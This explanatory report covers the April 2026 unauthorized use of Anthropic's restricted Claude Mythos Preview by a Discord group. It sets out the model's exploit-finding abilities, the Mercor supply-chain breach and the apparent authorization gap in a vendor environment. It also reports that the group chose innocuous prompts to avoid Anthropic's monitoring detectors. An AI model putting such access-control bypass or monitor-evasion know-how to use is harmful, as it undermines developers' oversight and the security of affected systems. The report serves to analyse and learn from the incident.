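# The unauthorized access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

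## What was Claude Mythos Preview, and who was allowed to use it?

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic let only selected organizations use it, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. On 21 April, Bloomberg News reported that a small group of people in a private Discord channel had been using the model since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to use some of Anthropic's models for evaluation work. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating the report.

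Almost every public detail of the intrusion comes from one person, the contractor's worker, who was also Bloomberg's anonymous source. The background is better documented, because Anthropic published at length on the model and on who was given access. These publications are, however, a company's account of its own product.

### How people use a hosted model

Mythos Preview runs on servers owned by Anthropic or a cloud company, and its users reach it over the internet. Anthropic's *API overview* describes the steps for programmers. A customer opens an account and creates a key, a secret string of characters that works much like a password. The customer's program then sends each request to a fixed online address, called the endpoint, with the key and the name of a model. The server checks the key, runs the model and returns the answer.

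Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is one of the hosts. Its public documentation page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives the model's exact name (anthropic.claude-mythos-preview), the pattern of the endpoint's address and a few lines of sample code for sending the model a question. AWS also labels the model a gated research preview, so a stranger without an approved account who copies the sample code should get nothing back. On AWS, at least, the protection does not depend on keeping the name or the address secret.

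Security engineers divide access control into authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorization, which determines what that person may use. In the glossary kept by NIST, the US standards agency, the *authenticate* entry centers on verifying the identity of a user, process or device, and the *authorization* entry on the access privileges granted to them. When a worker at an outside company logs in with a valid key, the system must still determine whether that key should reach Mythos Preview or only the older models the worker's job requires. If it checks permissions loosely, it can give people a restricted model even when it has identified them correctly.

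Anthropic also can't always tell from a key which person is using it. Its servers attach to each response the identifier of the organization that owns the key and usually that of the workspace, a subdivision that customers set up to keep projects separate.

None of this gives the user a copy of the model. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. The research organization RAND describes an attacker with stolen weights as having a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that people can run models with public weights on their own or rented computers, which leaves less room for monitoring than access through a developer's interface. Someone who only sends requests to a hosted model, with or without permission, loses access as soon as the developer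 cancels the key or closes the endpoint. A restricted release, in which the developer keeps the model on servers it controls or contracts for and admits only approved users, relies on that power to cut people off. Bloomberg's report concerned use of a hosted model. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026), the document on abilities and risks published with Mythos Preview, that the systems holding its weights have significant additional security measures.

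### What Anthropic reported on 7 April

To break into a computer through its software, an attacker must find a vulnerability, an error in a program that someone could abuse, and then build an exploit, the working attack that abuses it. The research group Epoch AI stresses in its review of Mythos Preview that an attack needs both. Anthropic's best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding errors but bad at exploiting them. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could do both, often with no human help after the first instruction, including with zero-days, flaws that the software's own developers do not know about.

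*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple method Anthropic's security researchers used. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, identified a possible vulnerability, ran the program to test it, and wrote either a report with a demonstration attack or a note that it had found nothing. To avoid finding the same bug repeatedly, the researchers ran many copies of the model at once and assigned each a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs. A final copy then filtered out reports that were valid but trivial.

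One search of this kind turned up a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw was in the code for TCP, the protocol computers use to exchange data as a stream of numbered bytes. A receiving machine can tell the sender which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps that remain. Its code checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but didn't check the start, which was harmless by itself. But Mythos Preview found another error later in the code. If a single report closed the only gap on the list and also opened a new one, the program tried to attach the new entry to one it had just deleted, and crashed. This looked impossible to trigger, because the start of the range would have to be both below the gap and above the highest byte acknowledged so far. However, the byte numbers have 32 bits and return to zero after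 reaching their maximum. By choosing a start roughly two billion away from the real range, an attacker could satisfy both conditions and crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP.

The whole OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and yielded several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

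A second case went further than crashing a machine. Browsers run website code inside a sandbox, a confined space meant to keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer, and the operating system adds another sandbox. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that chained four vulnerabilities to escape both. In related work, the researchers, this time working with the model, built a web page that let an attacker write to the core of any visitor's operating system.

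Outsiders could check little of this on 7 April. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so the researchers withheld the details, including those of the browser exploits. They instead published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld reports so that readers could later confirm that the reports had existed in April. The OpenBSD flaw is easier to check because its maintainers had fixed it and the explanation is public.

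The best-known figure in the announcement is 181, the number of working exploits that Carlini and colleagues report Mythos Preview produced from a set of errors in the browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic explains in the system card that the test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and other defenses, and that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, both since patched. The figure is good evidence of a jump from one model to the next, but it does not mean that Mythos Preview had 181 ways to break into anyone's browser. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found an improvement over earlier models in its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

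A more modest example in the same post may matter most for the question of unauthorized users. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic said it withheld the model mainly because of its hacking skill. The same ability that helps a defender find and fix an error also helps an attacker find and exploit it. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) returned to the decision in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They wrote that they had worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and then assemble them into a complete one.

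Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of commitments on catastrophic risk. Its overall conclusion under the policy was that catastrophic risks remained low.

Anthropic restricted the release to give defenders a head start, because it expected similar abilities to spread before long. Carlini and colleagues expect that powerful models will eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automated bug-finding tools did, because developers will be able to catch errors before new code ships. They are less sure about the period before that, when attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly. How much the head start helps depends on how many flaws people fix while it lasts.

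Anthropic ran automated detectors on Mythos Preview that flagged three kinds of use: plainly prohibited work, such as writing computer worms; high-risk work, such as developing exploits; and everyday security work that could also help an attacker, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The detectors did not block anything, because a defender testing a system does much the same things as an intruder, and Anthropic did not want to get in the way of users it had vetted. In models for general release, it planned to block the prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, the high-risk ones.

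I would expect nobody to object to that for a trusted bank or software company.

The drawback was that most of the protection depended on choosing who could use the model. If an outsider gained access, their use would have been monitored and the model could still have refused requests, but the detectors would not have blocked anything automatically.

### Project Glasswing and its users

Anthropic called the access program Project Glasswing, after a butterfly with transparent wings. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's 7 April announcement, named twelve launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four are known chiefly for hardware (Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and the network equipment maker Cisco), and two sell security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other three are the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, which supports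 open-source software, and Anthropic itself. The company had also extended access to "over 40 additional organizations" that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

News outlets have counted these users differently. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from 19 April, put the total at around 40 organizations, of which Anthropic had announced 12. That counts the launch partners among the 40, whereas Anthropic's wording adds the 40 to the launch partners, for a total slightly above 50. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), from 2 June, fits the higher total, since it refers to "roughly 50 initial partners" and adds about 150 more organizations. Later in June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 as an upgrade for the program, alongside Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards.

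The partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity work on their own code and on open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for at least 5,000 searches on the scale of the OpenBSD one, and gave another $4 million to open-source security organizations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. From the start, they could reach the model through Anthropic's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

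People outside the partner list had also been involved with the model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Outside testers, including some government organizations, had evaluated it before the launch, and many partners had already worked with it for several weeks by 7 April. Anthropic had hired security contractors to check the bug reports. It also pays data work platforms for workers who compare, evaluate and try to break its models, but it describes this work only in general terms and does not list which models the workers can access.

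### The US government's uneven access

Two anonymous sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), a foreign intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, was using Mythos Preview. At the same time, the department was trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk". The dispute had begun in contract talks, where the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes and Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. Anthropic declined to comment on the NSA's use, and the agency did not respond. The NSA's British counterparts had said publicly that they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

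Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources as saying that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have the model. CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect power plants, banks and other essential services. The article appeared on 21 April, the same day as Bloomberg's report on the Discord group. On launch day, however, a company official had said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Anthropic was briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on the model's risks and benefits. A testing center within Commerce was reportedly trying the model, and the Treasury was negotiating for access.

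It is unclear why CISA got access late. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, but Axios could not establish whether that turmoil played a part. Axios reported on 16 April that the White House and Anthropic were discussing wider federal use (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). CISA got full access only in June, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), and even then the White House had set no clear parameters for using it. If Bloomberg's source is right, a few people on Discord had access to the model about two months before CISA did.

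### Two earlier lapses

Anthropic had lost control of internal material twice in the weeks before the launch. On 26 March the magazine Fortune revealed that close to 3,000 unpublished files from the company's website system were open to anyone who knew how to request them. According to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), the system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and nobody had done so for these files. After Fortune contacted Anthropic, the company closed public access to the files and blamed "human error in the CMS [content management system] configuration".

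The files included a draft blog post about a model named Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026) reported the same evening, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that the draft described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders early access. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers. The model's name and reputation were therefore public twelve days before the official announcement.

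Five days after that leak, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) traces the mistake to a debugging file included in a routine update. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage with nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines of code, and within hours people had copied it across the code-sharing site GitHub. It was the tool's second such leak in just over a year. Anthropic called it a packaging issue caused by human error, "not a security breach", and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. According to Anthropic, neither leak exposed its AI systems or gave anyone a way to use Mythos Preview.

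## How did the Discord group get in?

According to the contractor's worker, the group guessed where Claude Mythos Preview was on the internet and then reached it with access the worker already had for a job. The group based its guess on details from a data breach at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) cites this one worker, who feared reprisal and asked for anonymity, and documents that its reporters viewed. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* says Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Those are decent evidence that the group could use the model, but they don't show how it got access. Anthropic told Bloomberg only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments",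 meaning the systems an outside company's staff use to reach Anthropic's models. That statement supports the worker's account of where the access happened, but the worker is the only source for the rest of the method.

### A channel that hunts for unreleased models

According to Bloomberg, the users belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where people look for information about unreleased AI models. Members run bots that search sites such as GitHub for details that Anthropic and other developers have left on unsecured pages. The worker also mentioned common internet research tools of the kind that security professionals use. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* has the longest published quotations from Bloomberg's account of the method.

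The draft blog post that leaked in March had already revealed the name Claude Mythos to hobbyists like these, but it did not settle what the model would be called. Anthropic used both Capybara and Claude Mythos in the passages that Fortune (2026) quotes.

The group needed the model's location as well as its name. The worker said they worked it out from the format Anthropic had used for its other models, details of which had come out in the breach at Mercor.

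### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce data that improves AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A company with such customers holds material from several competing developers.

The trouble began further up the supply chain, with LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system ran on its code. Attackers had already tampered with Trivy. Because LiteLLM had not specified which version to use, the build system ran a tampered one in the same environment that held the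 credentials for publishing new releases. The attackers took those credentials, and at 10:39 UTC on 24 March they put a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public store from which programmers download Python software. They added a second soon afterwards.

PyPI quarantined both poisoned versions after about 40 minutes. But developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to the security firm Snyk, and the poisoned versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, says that the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder downloaded data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the poisoned releases to 27 March, which conflicts with both LiteLLM's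 timestamp and the 24 March start date in Mercor's letter.

Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP, but a different gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have the Mercor data. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that Lapsus$ announced on 30 March that it had four terabytes, and that the alleged price of a nonexclusive copy was $1 million. Nolan could not establish how Lapsus$ got the data, but researchers at the security firm Wiz believed the two groups had recently started to cooperate. Mercor confirmed the incident within days. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which was tracking the wider campaign, described Mercor as the first organization to officially acknowledge being hit by TeamPCP's attacks.

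Accounts of the damage differ widely. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The data may have included the personal details of more than 40,000 people. According to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), Mercor faced at least seven class-action suits by late April over exposed information that included biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers.

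Mercor (2026) gave a much milder account on 25 June, when it announced that its investigation was complete. It wrote that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. It also called the impact on customer information very limited, because many customers run the work on their own platforms. Both sides had reasons to distort the facts, since Lapsus$ was selling the data and Mercor was defending itself in court and trying to keep its customers. Mercor has confirmed that someone took data, but it did not confirm the hackers' totals in that statement.

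Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Google was reportedly assessing the breach too. The Next Web's opening summary also lists Anthropic among the companies investigating, but the article later reports that Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure. Mercor wrote that by June every frontier lab had increased its work with the company.

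### What the leak gave away about Anthropic

Very little is public about the link between the Mercor data and Mythos Preview. Anthropic was a customer, so Mercor could well have held details of how Anthropic labels or hosts its models. The only other public evidence is the worker's remark to Bloomberg. Kannegieter noted in the week of the Mythos Preview announcement that nobody knew specifically what had leaked, or how much of it concerned the developers' methods rather than the experts' personal data.

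In a forum post, Tymoteusz quotes a version of the Bloomberg passage in which the breach revealed "formatting details". This suggests a pattern that someone could extrapolate to a new model, rather than a password or the location of Mythos Preview itself.

The names of Anthropic's released models and its ordinary endpoint are public, so if the group needed leaked details, it was probably looking for somewhere less public, such as a site or service that Anthropic keeps for outside evaluators. Given Mercor's remark about customers' own platforms, one possibility is that such details ended up in its files through the experts who log in to those platforms. They need the platform's address, which could easily appear in an instruction, a chat message or a screenshot. This is speculation, since nobody has published the document.

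It is also unclear how the Discord group saw the material. Lapsus$ had posted samples on its leak site, apparently including internal chat messages and support tickets. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes the information as publicly available, which could refer to those samples. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the theft to other hackers, which would mean the Discord users benefited from the Mercor breach without taking part in it.

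### From 7 to 21 April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, eight days after Lapsus$ advertised the Mercor data. The worker told Bloomberg that the Discord group was using the model the day it was announced.

Any explanation of why it took only a day is partly guesswork. The announcement gave the model's full public name, which the March draft had left open and which would have been useful to anyone extrapolating from a naming pattern. The model was also already running, since testing had begun weeks earlier. Information Security Buzz reports that the group made many attempts after the launch before it succeeded. If so, it made them all within a few hours, because the same article dates the access to the day of the announcement.

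The group also relied on access that the worker had before the announcement. The worker had permission to use Anthropic models, and software for evaluating them, through a company for which the worker had done contract work. Bloomberg withheld that company's name for security reasons. A vendor other than Mercor is more likely, because Bloomberg openly names Mercor as the source of the leaked details, which would be odd if it were also protecting Mercor's identity. Mercor is still possible, since it employs people to do this sort of work.

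It is unclear whether the worker still had the job. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) refers to someone currently employed at the contractor. In the passages on Slashdot, Bloomberg writes only that the person "has permission" to use the models and has "performed contract work" evaluating them. If the work was over, someone should have withdrawn the permission.

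The group then used the model regularly for two weeks, mostly for what it said were harmless tasks. Bloomberg published its report on 21 April at 9:41 pm UTC, and Anthropic announced its investigation the same day. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's retelling, the group still had access when the report came out. No published account gives the dates when the worker first received permission, the other members started using the model, or the demonstration for Bloomberg took place.

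### Why a guess was not enough

Knowing a hosted model's address should not be enough to use it. A stranger who guesses the address, or copies the address pattern from Amazon's documentation, still has to pass both authentication and authorization.

The vendor environment already recognized the worker as a legitimate user, so the group did not have to bypass authentication. The system seems to have failed to check whether that user was allowed to use that particular model. Most likely, a valid user requested a model they had not been granted, and the system did not refuse the request. This is an inference, since neither Anthropic nor the vendor has published the technical cause.

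In *Mythos*, the blogger Kyars (2026) makes the fullest argument that overly broad permissions let the group in, calling the episode "mostly a permissions bug with better branding". Kyars writes that guessing a sensitive address should produce an error, either "not found" or "forbidden". Kyars considers it a minor matter that outsiders could predict the address, because many internal names are predictable. In this view, the real fault was that permission to use the vendor environment, or an evaluation account within it, covered more than it should have. Kyars has no inside information and says only that this "appears" to have happened.

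Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. One is that the vendor environment had no access controls, so anyone with the address could get in. The worker's permission would then have been irrelevant, but Bloomberg introduces it with the word "crucially". The other is that Anthropic had cleared the worker to evaluate Mythos Preview, and the worker let friends in. But someone with that clearance would normally be told the model's location and wouldn't need to make an educated guess. This objection is strong but not conclusive, since a company may be cleared for a model without telling every evaluator where to find it.

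The worker also claimed that the group could use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". If that is true, the fault looks more like one broad permission that covered everything in the same place than a single setting that someone forgot in the rush of launch day. A Slashdot commenter proposed such an arrangement, in which Anthropic tied Mythos Preview to a general group for previewing new models and trusted its members not to go looking. The commenter had no evidence for this beyond the Bloomberg passages.

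Even if the inference is right, the public facts don't show whether the missing check was Anthropic's or the vendor's. If Anthropic had approved the vendor to work with Mythos Preview, its servers might have accepted requests from anyone on the vendor's staff, because a key doesn't always identify the person using it. The vendor would then have been responsible for limiting access to the evaluators assigned to the model. If Anthropic had never approved the vendor for this model, then its own permissions were wrong. The Next Web places most of the responsibility on the vendor, describing a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of the outside company. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer at Noma Security, was more cautious in Information Security Buzz, where she described "a boundary failure between trusted environments".

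The worker had permission to use some Anthropic models, but as far as anyone knows, the rest of the group had none. Bloomberg's published passages do not explain how the others got access. They may have used the worker's login or key, or the worker may have passed their requests along. Checking permissions for each model would have kept the worker, and therefore the others, out of Mythos Preview, but it would not have stopped an evaluator who was cleared for the model from sharing access with friends.

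Some commentators focused instead on the Project Glasswing partners. David Lindner, a security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". John Gallagher of Viakoo Labs found it odd that unauthorized use would go unnoticed, and thought it much more likely that someone would subvert an authorized user at a partner. Both may be right about the general risk, but Anthropic said the reported access occurred in the environment of one of its own vendors. No one has reported that a partner's employee was involved, so a shorter partner list would probably not have prevented it.

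### Conflicting accounts of the method

Within two days of Bloomberg's report, several accounts of how the group got in were circulating. Most began as slightly loose paraphrases of Bloomberg, but at least one has no visible basis in its reporting.

The most common version, which The Next Web repeats in its summary, is that the group guessed a web address (URL). This version comes from Bloomberg, which reported an educated guess about the model's "online location". That phrase could mean a web address, but it could also mean a model name or an entry in an evaluation tool, and nobody has justified the narrower reading. The version misleads mainly when a headline leaves out the worker. Ram Varadarajan, the head of the security company Acalvio, included both the worker and the guess when he said that the breach took "a contractor, a URL pattern, and a Day-One guess".

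The claim that the group got in "by just changing a model name" comes from an emailed comment by Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, quoted in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026). Fry said "reportedly" and gave no source. The claim is plausible, since on a system with one fixed address only the model's name would be left to guess, but it is more specific than anything in the passages quoted from Bloomberg. Kyars looked for a credible public source for the address or model name the group used and found none.

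The group used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor, as The Decoder correctly writes. That member took part willingly, so the credentials were not stolen from the contractor. In Information Security Buzz, Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens wrongly describes this as "impersonating someone with existing access". At most, the other members may have posed as the contractor to the server if they used the same login. Sarkar also credits Anthropic with having detected and contained the breach, but Anthropic had said only that it was investigating a report and had no evidence of activity beyond the vendor environment.

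The most doubtful version involves penetration testers, specialists hired to find weak spots in a company's systems by attacking them. According to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026), unauthorized users exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors that had access for such testing. Hackread attributes this to "the report" in a passage about Bloomberg's story. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) repeats the claim about shared accounts and keys, attributes it to Bloomberg, and then calls shared credentials the documented way in.

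Bloomberg's account of the method, as Slashdot quotes it, doesn't mention penetration testers or shared accounts. It describes one person with permission to evaluate models. Gizmodo, The Decoder, The Next Web and Quiroz-Gutierrez retell Bloomberg's story and don't mention them either. The difference matters because a penetration tester might have had a legitimate reason to use a model that is good at hacking, and an account shared among many people would point to a failure to identify users, rather than a failure to limit what an identified user could reach. The version involving penetration testers and shared accounts shouldn't be relied on unless better evidence appears.

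Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* makes a smaller error when it says that the worker opened the model to "colleagues". Bloomberg describes them as members of a Discord channel, and nothing suggests that they worked together. Tom's Hardware also presents the affair as a chain in which a breach at LiteLLM caused one at Mercor, which then caused one at Anthropic. The first link is well documented, but the second is much weaker, because the leaked details only helped with the guess, which would have been of little use without the worker's permission.

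In the same week, online posts under the name ShinyHunters, a name known from other data thefts, separately alleged access to internal systems connected with Mythos. Botcrawl describes the accompanying images, which appear to show a user management panel, security alerts, and charts of request volume and cost. If the images are genuine, they would suggest a much deeper intrusion than the one Bloomberg reported. But no outside reporting supports them, and Botcrawl warns that such dashboards could be staged or come from an unrelated system.

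## What did the group do with the model, and how do we know?

According to the contractor's worker, the group used Mythos Preview regularly for about two weeks, tried it on simple tasks such as building websites, and never asked it for anything related to cybersecurity. Bloomberg saw the model working, so the group almost certainly could use it. Almost everything else about the group's activity depends on the worker's account.

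### What the worker described

In the passages of Bloomberg's account that appear on Slashdot, the worker said that the group had not run "cybersecurity-related prompts" and preferred tasks like building simple websites, the only example given. Nobody has published the number of prompts, the other tasks the group tried, or any of the model's answers.

The sources are also vague about how often the group used the model. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes the opening of Bloomberg's story, which says the group had used Mythos Preview "regularly" since 7 April. That could mean a few people each tried the model on some evenings, but Quiroz-Gutierrez changes the word to "continuously", which suggests much heavier use.

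Some retellings also narrow the worker's denial. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the group did not use the model for cyberattacks, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says it avoided "offensive tasks". The worker's denial also covered prompts that attack nobody, such as asking the model to search a program for flaws or write an exploit. If the denial is true, the group never tried the ability that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

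Such a broad denial is hard for one person to support, because a single prompt from any member would make it false. The worker could vouch for their own prompts, and if everyone used the worker's login, the account's history might also have shown the others' prompts. But if the others had separate access, the worker may only have been repeating what the others told them.

### Why the group avoided hacking prompts

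The worker said the group's members were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", and also that they chose harmless tasks to try to avoid detection by Anthropic. Both explanations can be true, but the second makes the choice of tasks much weaker evidence of good intentions.

The group may have used the model out of curiosity, which would fit the Discord channel's interest in unreleased models. Its members would probably have wanted to try a new Anthropic model whatever it was good at. A simple website is also a reasonable first test of a model that writes code. Generally available models could already build one, so the group was presumably more interested in how Mythos Preview handled the task than in the website.

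Tom's Hardware reports that the group wanted to keep Anthropic from noticing who was using the model and shutting off access. This motive is also plausible, since a request for a web page should not have triggered Anthropic's detectors for security work. It is unclear whether the members knew about the detectors or just assumed that hacking prompts would attract attention.

The group may have built websites because it had no interest in hacking, or because it wanted to hack but thought Anthropic was watching. Tom's Hardware writes that the group had not run any cybersecurity prompts "just yet", but those last two words are the outlet's own, and nothing in Bloomberg's quoted passages suggests that the group planned to start. Still, if fear of being caught held the members back, they might have behaved differently once they felt safe. The Next Web similarly argues that intent is not a reliable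 safeguard with a tool that can produce working exploits.

The members' wish to stay hidden also suggests that they knew Anthropic would object. Davies (2026), in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*, repeats Bloomberg's account that they tried several strategies to get in, so they did not find the model by accident.

On the other hand, the admission makes the worker somewhat more credible, because someone inventing an innocent story would probably have left out the part about hiding from Anthropic. But the worker feared reprisal, and so still had a reason to play down anything worse.

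The group was trying to escape notice, so showing the model to Bloomberg was an odd choice. A news story was bound to make Anthropic look for the access and try to close it. The worker's reason for going to the press is not public. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck Software suggested a possible incentive in comments to SiliconANGLE. He compared Anthropic's marketing to a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which players try to break into a target, and said that here "success includes claims of unauthorized access to Mythos". Mackey had no inside knowledge of the group, but if status was part of the appeal, its members had a reason to exaggerate how much they had accessed.

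### The claim about other unreleased models

Exaggeration is a particular concern with the worker's claim that the group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models. Bloomberg, citing the worker, writes that the group "has access to" them, which means only that a request would go through. Daring Fireball quotes The Verge as reporting that the other models "have also been accessed by the group", which means that the group actually used them. In its own commentary, Daring Fireball goes further and writes that the members "regularly access other unreleased Claude models".

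Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) more carefully presents this as one member's claim. Hackread is unreliable on how the group got in, but it correctly adds that there is no confirmed evidence for the claim.

The demonstration doesn't seem to show whether the group could use other models. Bloomberg describes "a live demonstration of the model", meaning Mythos Preview, and does not mention a test of any other. A screenshot could have shown a menu of model names, but a menu may list models that the account cannot use.

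"Unreleased" could also refer to Anthropic's next major model, a discarded experiment, or an early version of something already on sale. The worker's job may have included evaluating some of these, since a company that pays outsiders to evaluate its models may want them to do so before release. In that case the worker's own use would have been allowed, and the problem would have been sharing access with the group. The worker's remarks in the published passages are too brief to tell.

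If the claim is true, the group's unauthorized use may have started before 7 April. That date applies only to Mythos Preview, and the members could already have been trying other models in the same vendor environment. This would help explain how they found the new one within a day.

### How strong is the evidence?

Bloomberg's article describes one person and one demonstration, though some retellings suggest that several people spoke to Bloomberg. Tech Brew writes that "the Discord group" told Bloomberg about the access, and The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* refers to members who gave "live demonstrations to journalists". The screenshots also came from the worker, so they don't independently support the worker's story. Bloomberg also cites "documentation" that it viewed, which may be the screenshots or something more.

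The demonstration is still the best evidence available, because a model that answers new requests while a reporter watches is much harder to fake than a screenshot. It is less clear that the model was Mythos Preview. Someone could have mislabeled another Claude model, and asking a model for its name is a poor test because models are sometimes wrong about which version they are. The quoted passages don't describe how Bloomberg checked which model it was.

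Anthropic's response makes a hoax less likely but does not confirm the story. The company said the reported access was in a vendor's environment and did not dispute that it had happened. In an email to CBS News, reported in *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, it confirmed that it was investigating but did not say what the group had done. Anthropic had said that it had no evidence of an effect on its own systems or of activity beyond the vendor environment. Landymore misreads this in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Dangerous New Mythos AI*, reporting that the company "hasn't found any evidence of unauthorized access to Mythos", which would contradict the worker.

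The table grades each claim on the public evidence from April and lists the records that would be most useful for checking it.

| Claim | Public evidence | Strength | Useful records and who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group could use Mythos Preview when the worker showed it to Bloomberg | Live demonstration and screenshots | Strong | Server logs from the time of the demonstration (Anthropic, any cloud host, the vendor) |
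| Access began on 7 April | The worker's word | Weak | The first successful request in the logs (Anthropic, the vendor); any dated screenshots (Bloomberg) |
| The group used the model regularly for two weeks | The worker's word; the demonstration covers one moment | Moderate | Dates and numbers of requests (Anthropic, the vendor) |
| Only a handful of people used it | The worker's word | Weak | Login and network records (the vendor); channel membership and messages (Discord) |
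| Nobody sent a cybersecurity prompt | The worker's word | Weak | Stored prompts and detector alerts (Anthropic, possibly the vendor) |
| The members were curious and meant no harm | The worker's word; the channel's known purpose | Moderate for curiosity, weak for the rest | Messages from before and after 7 April (Discord, the members) |
| The group could use other unreleased models | The worker's word | Weak | Permissions and model names in the logs (Anthropic, the vendor) |

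### What the logs could show

The vendor may have the most detailed records of who was using the model. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who linked the activity to an external development platform, not to the production systems for Anthropic's ordinary customers. If they are right, the platform's login records could tell users apart, unless the group shared the worker's account. Investigators would then have to look for signs such as several network addresses in use at once, which would be imperfect evidence because one person can connect from several places.

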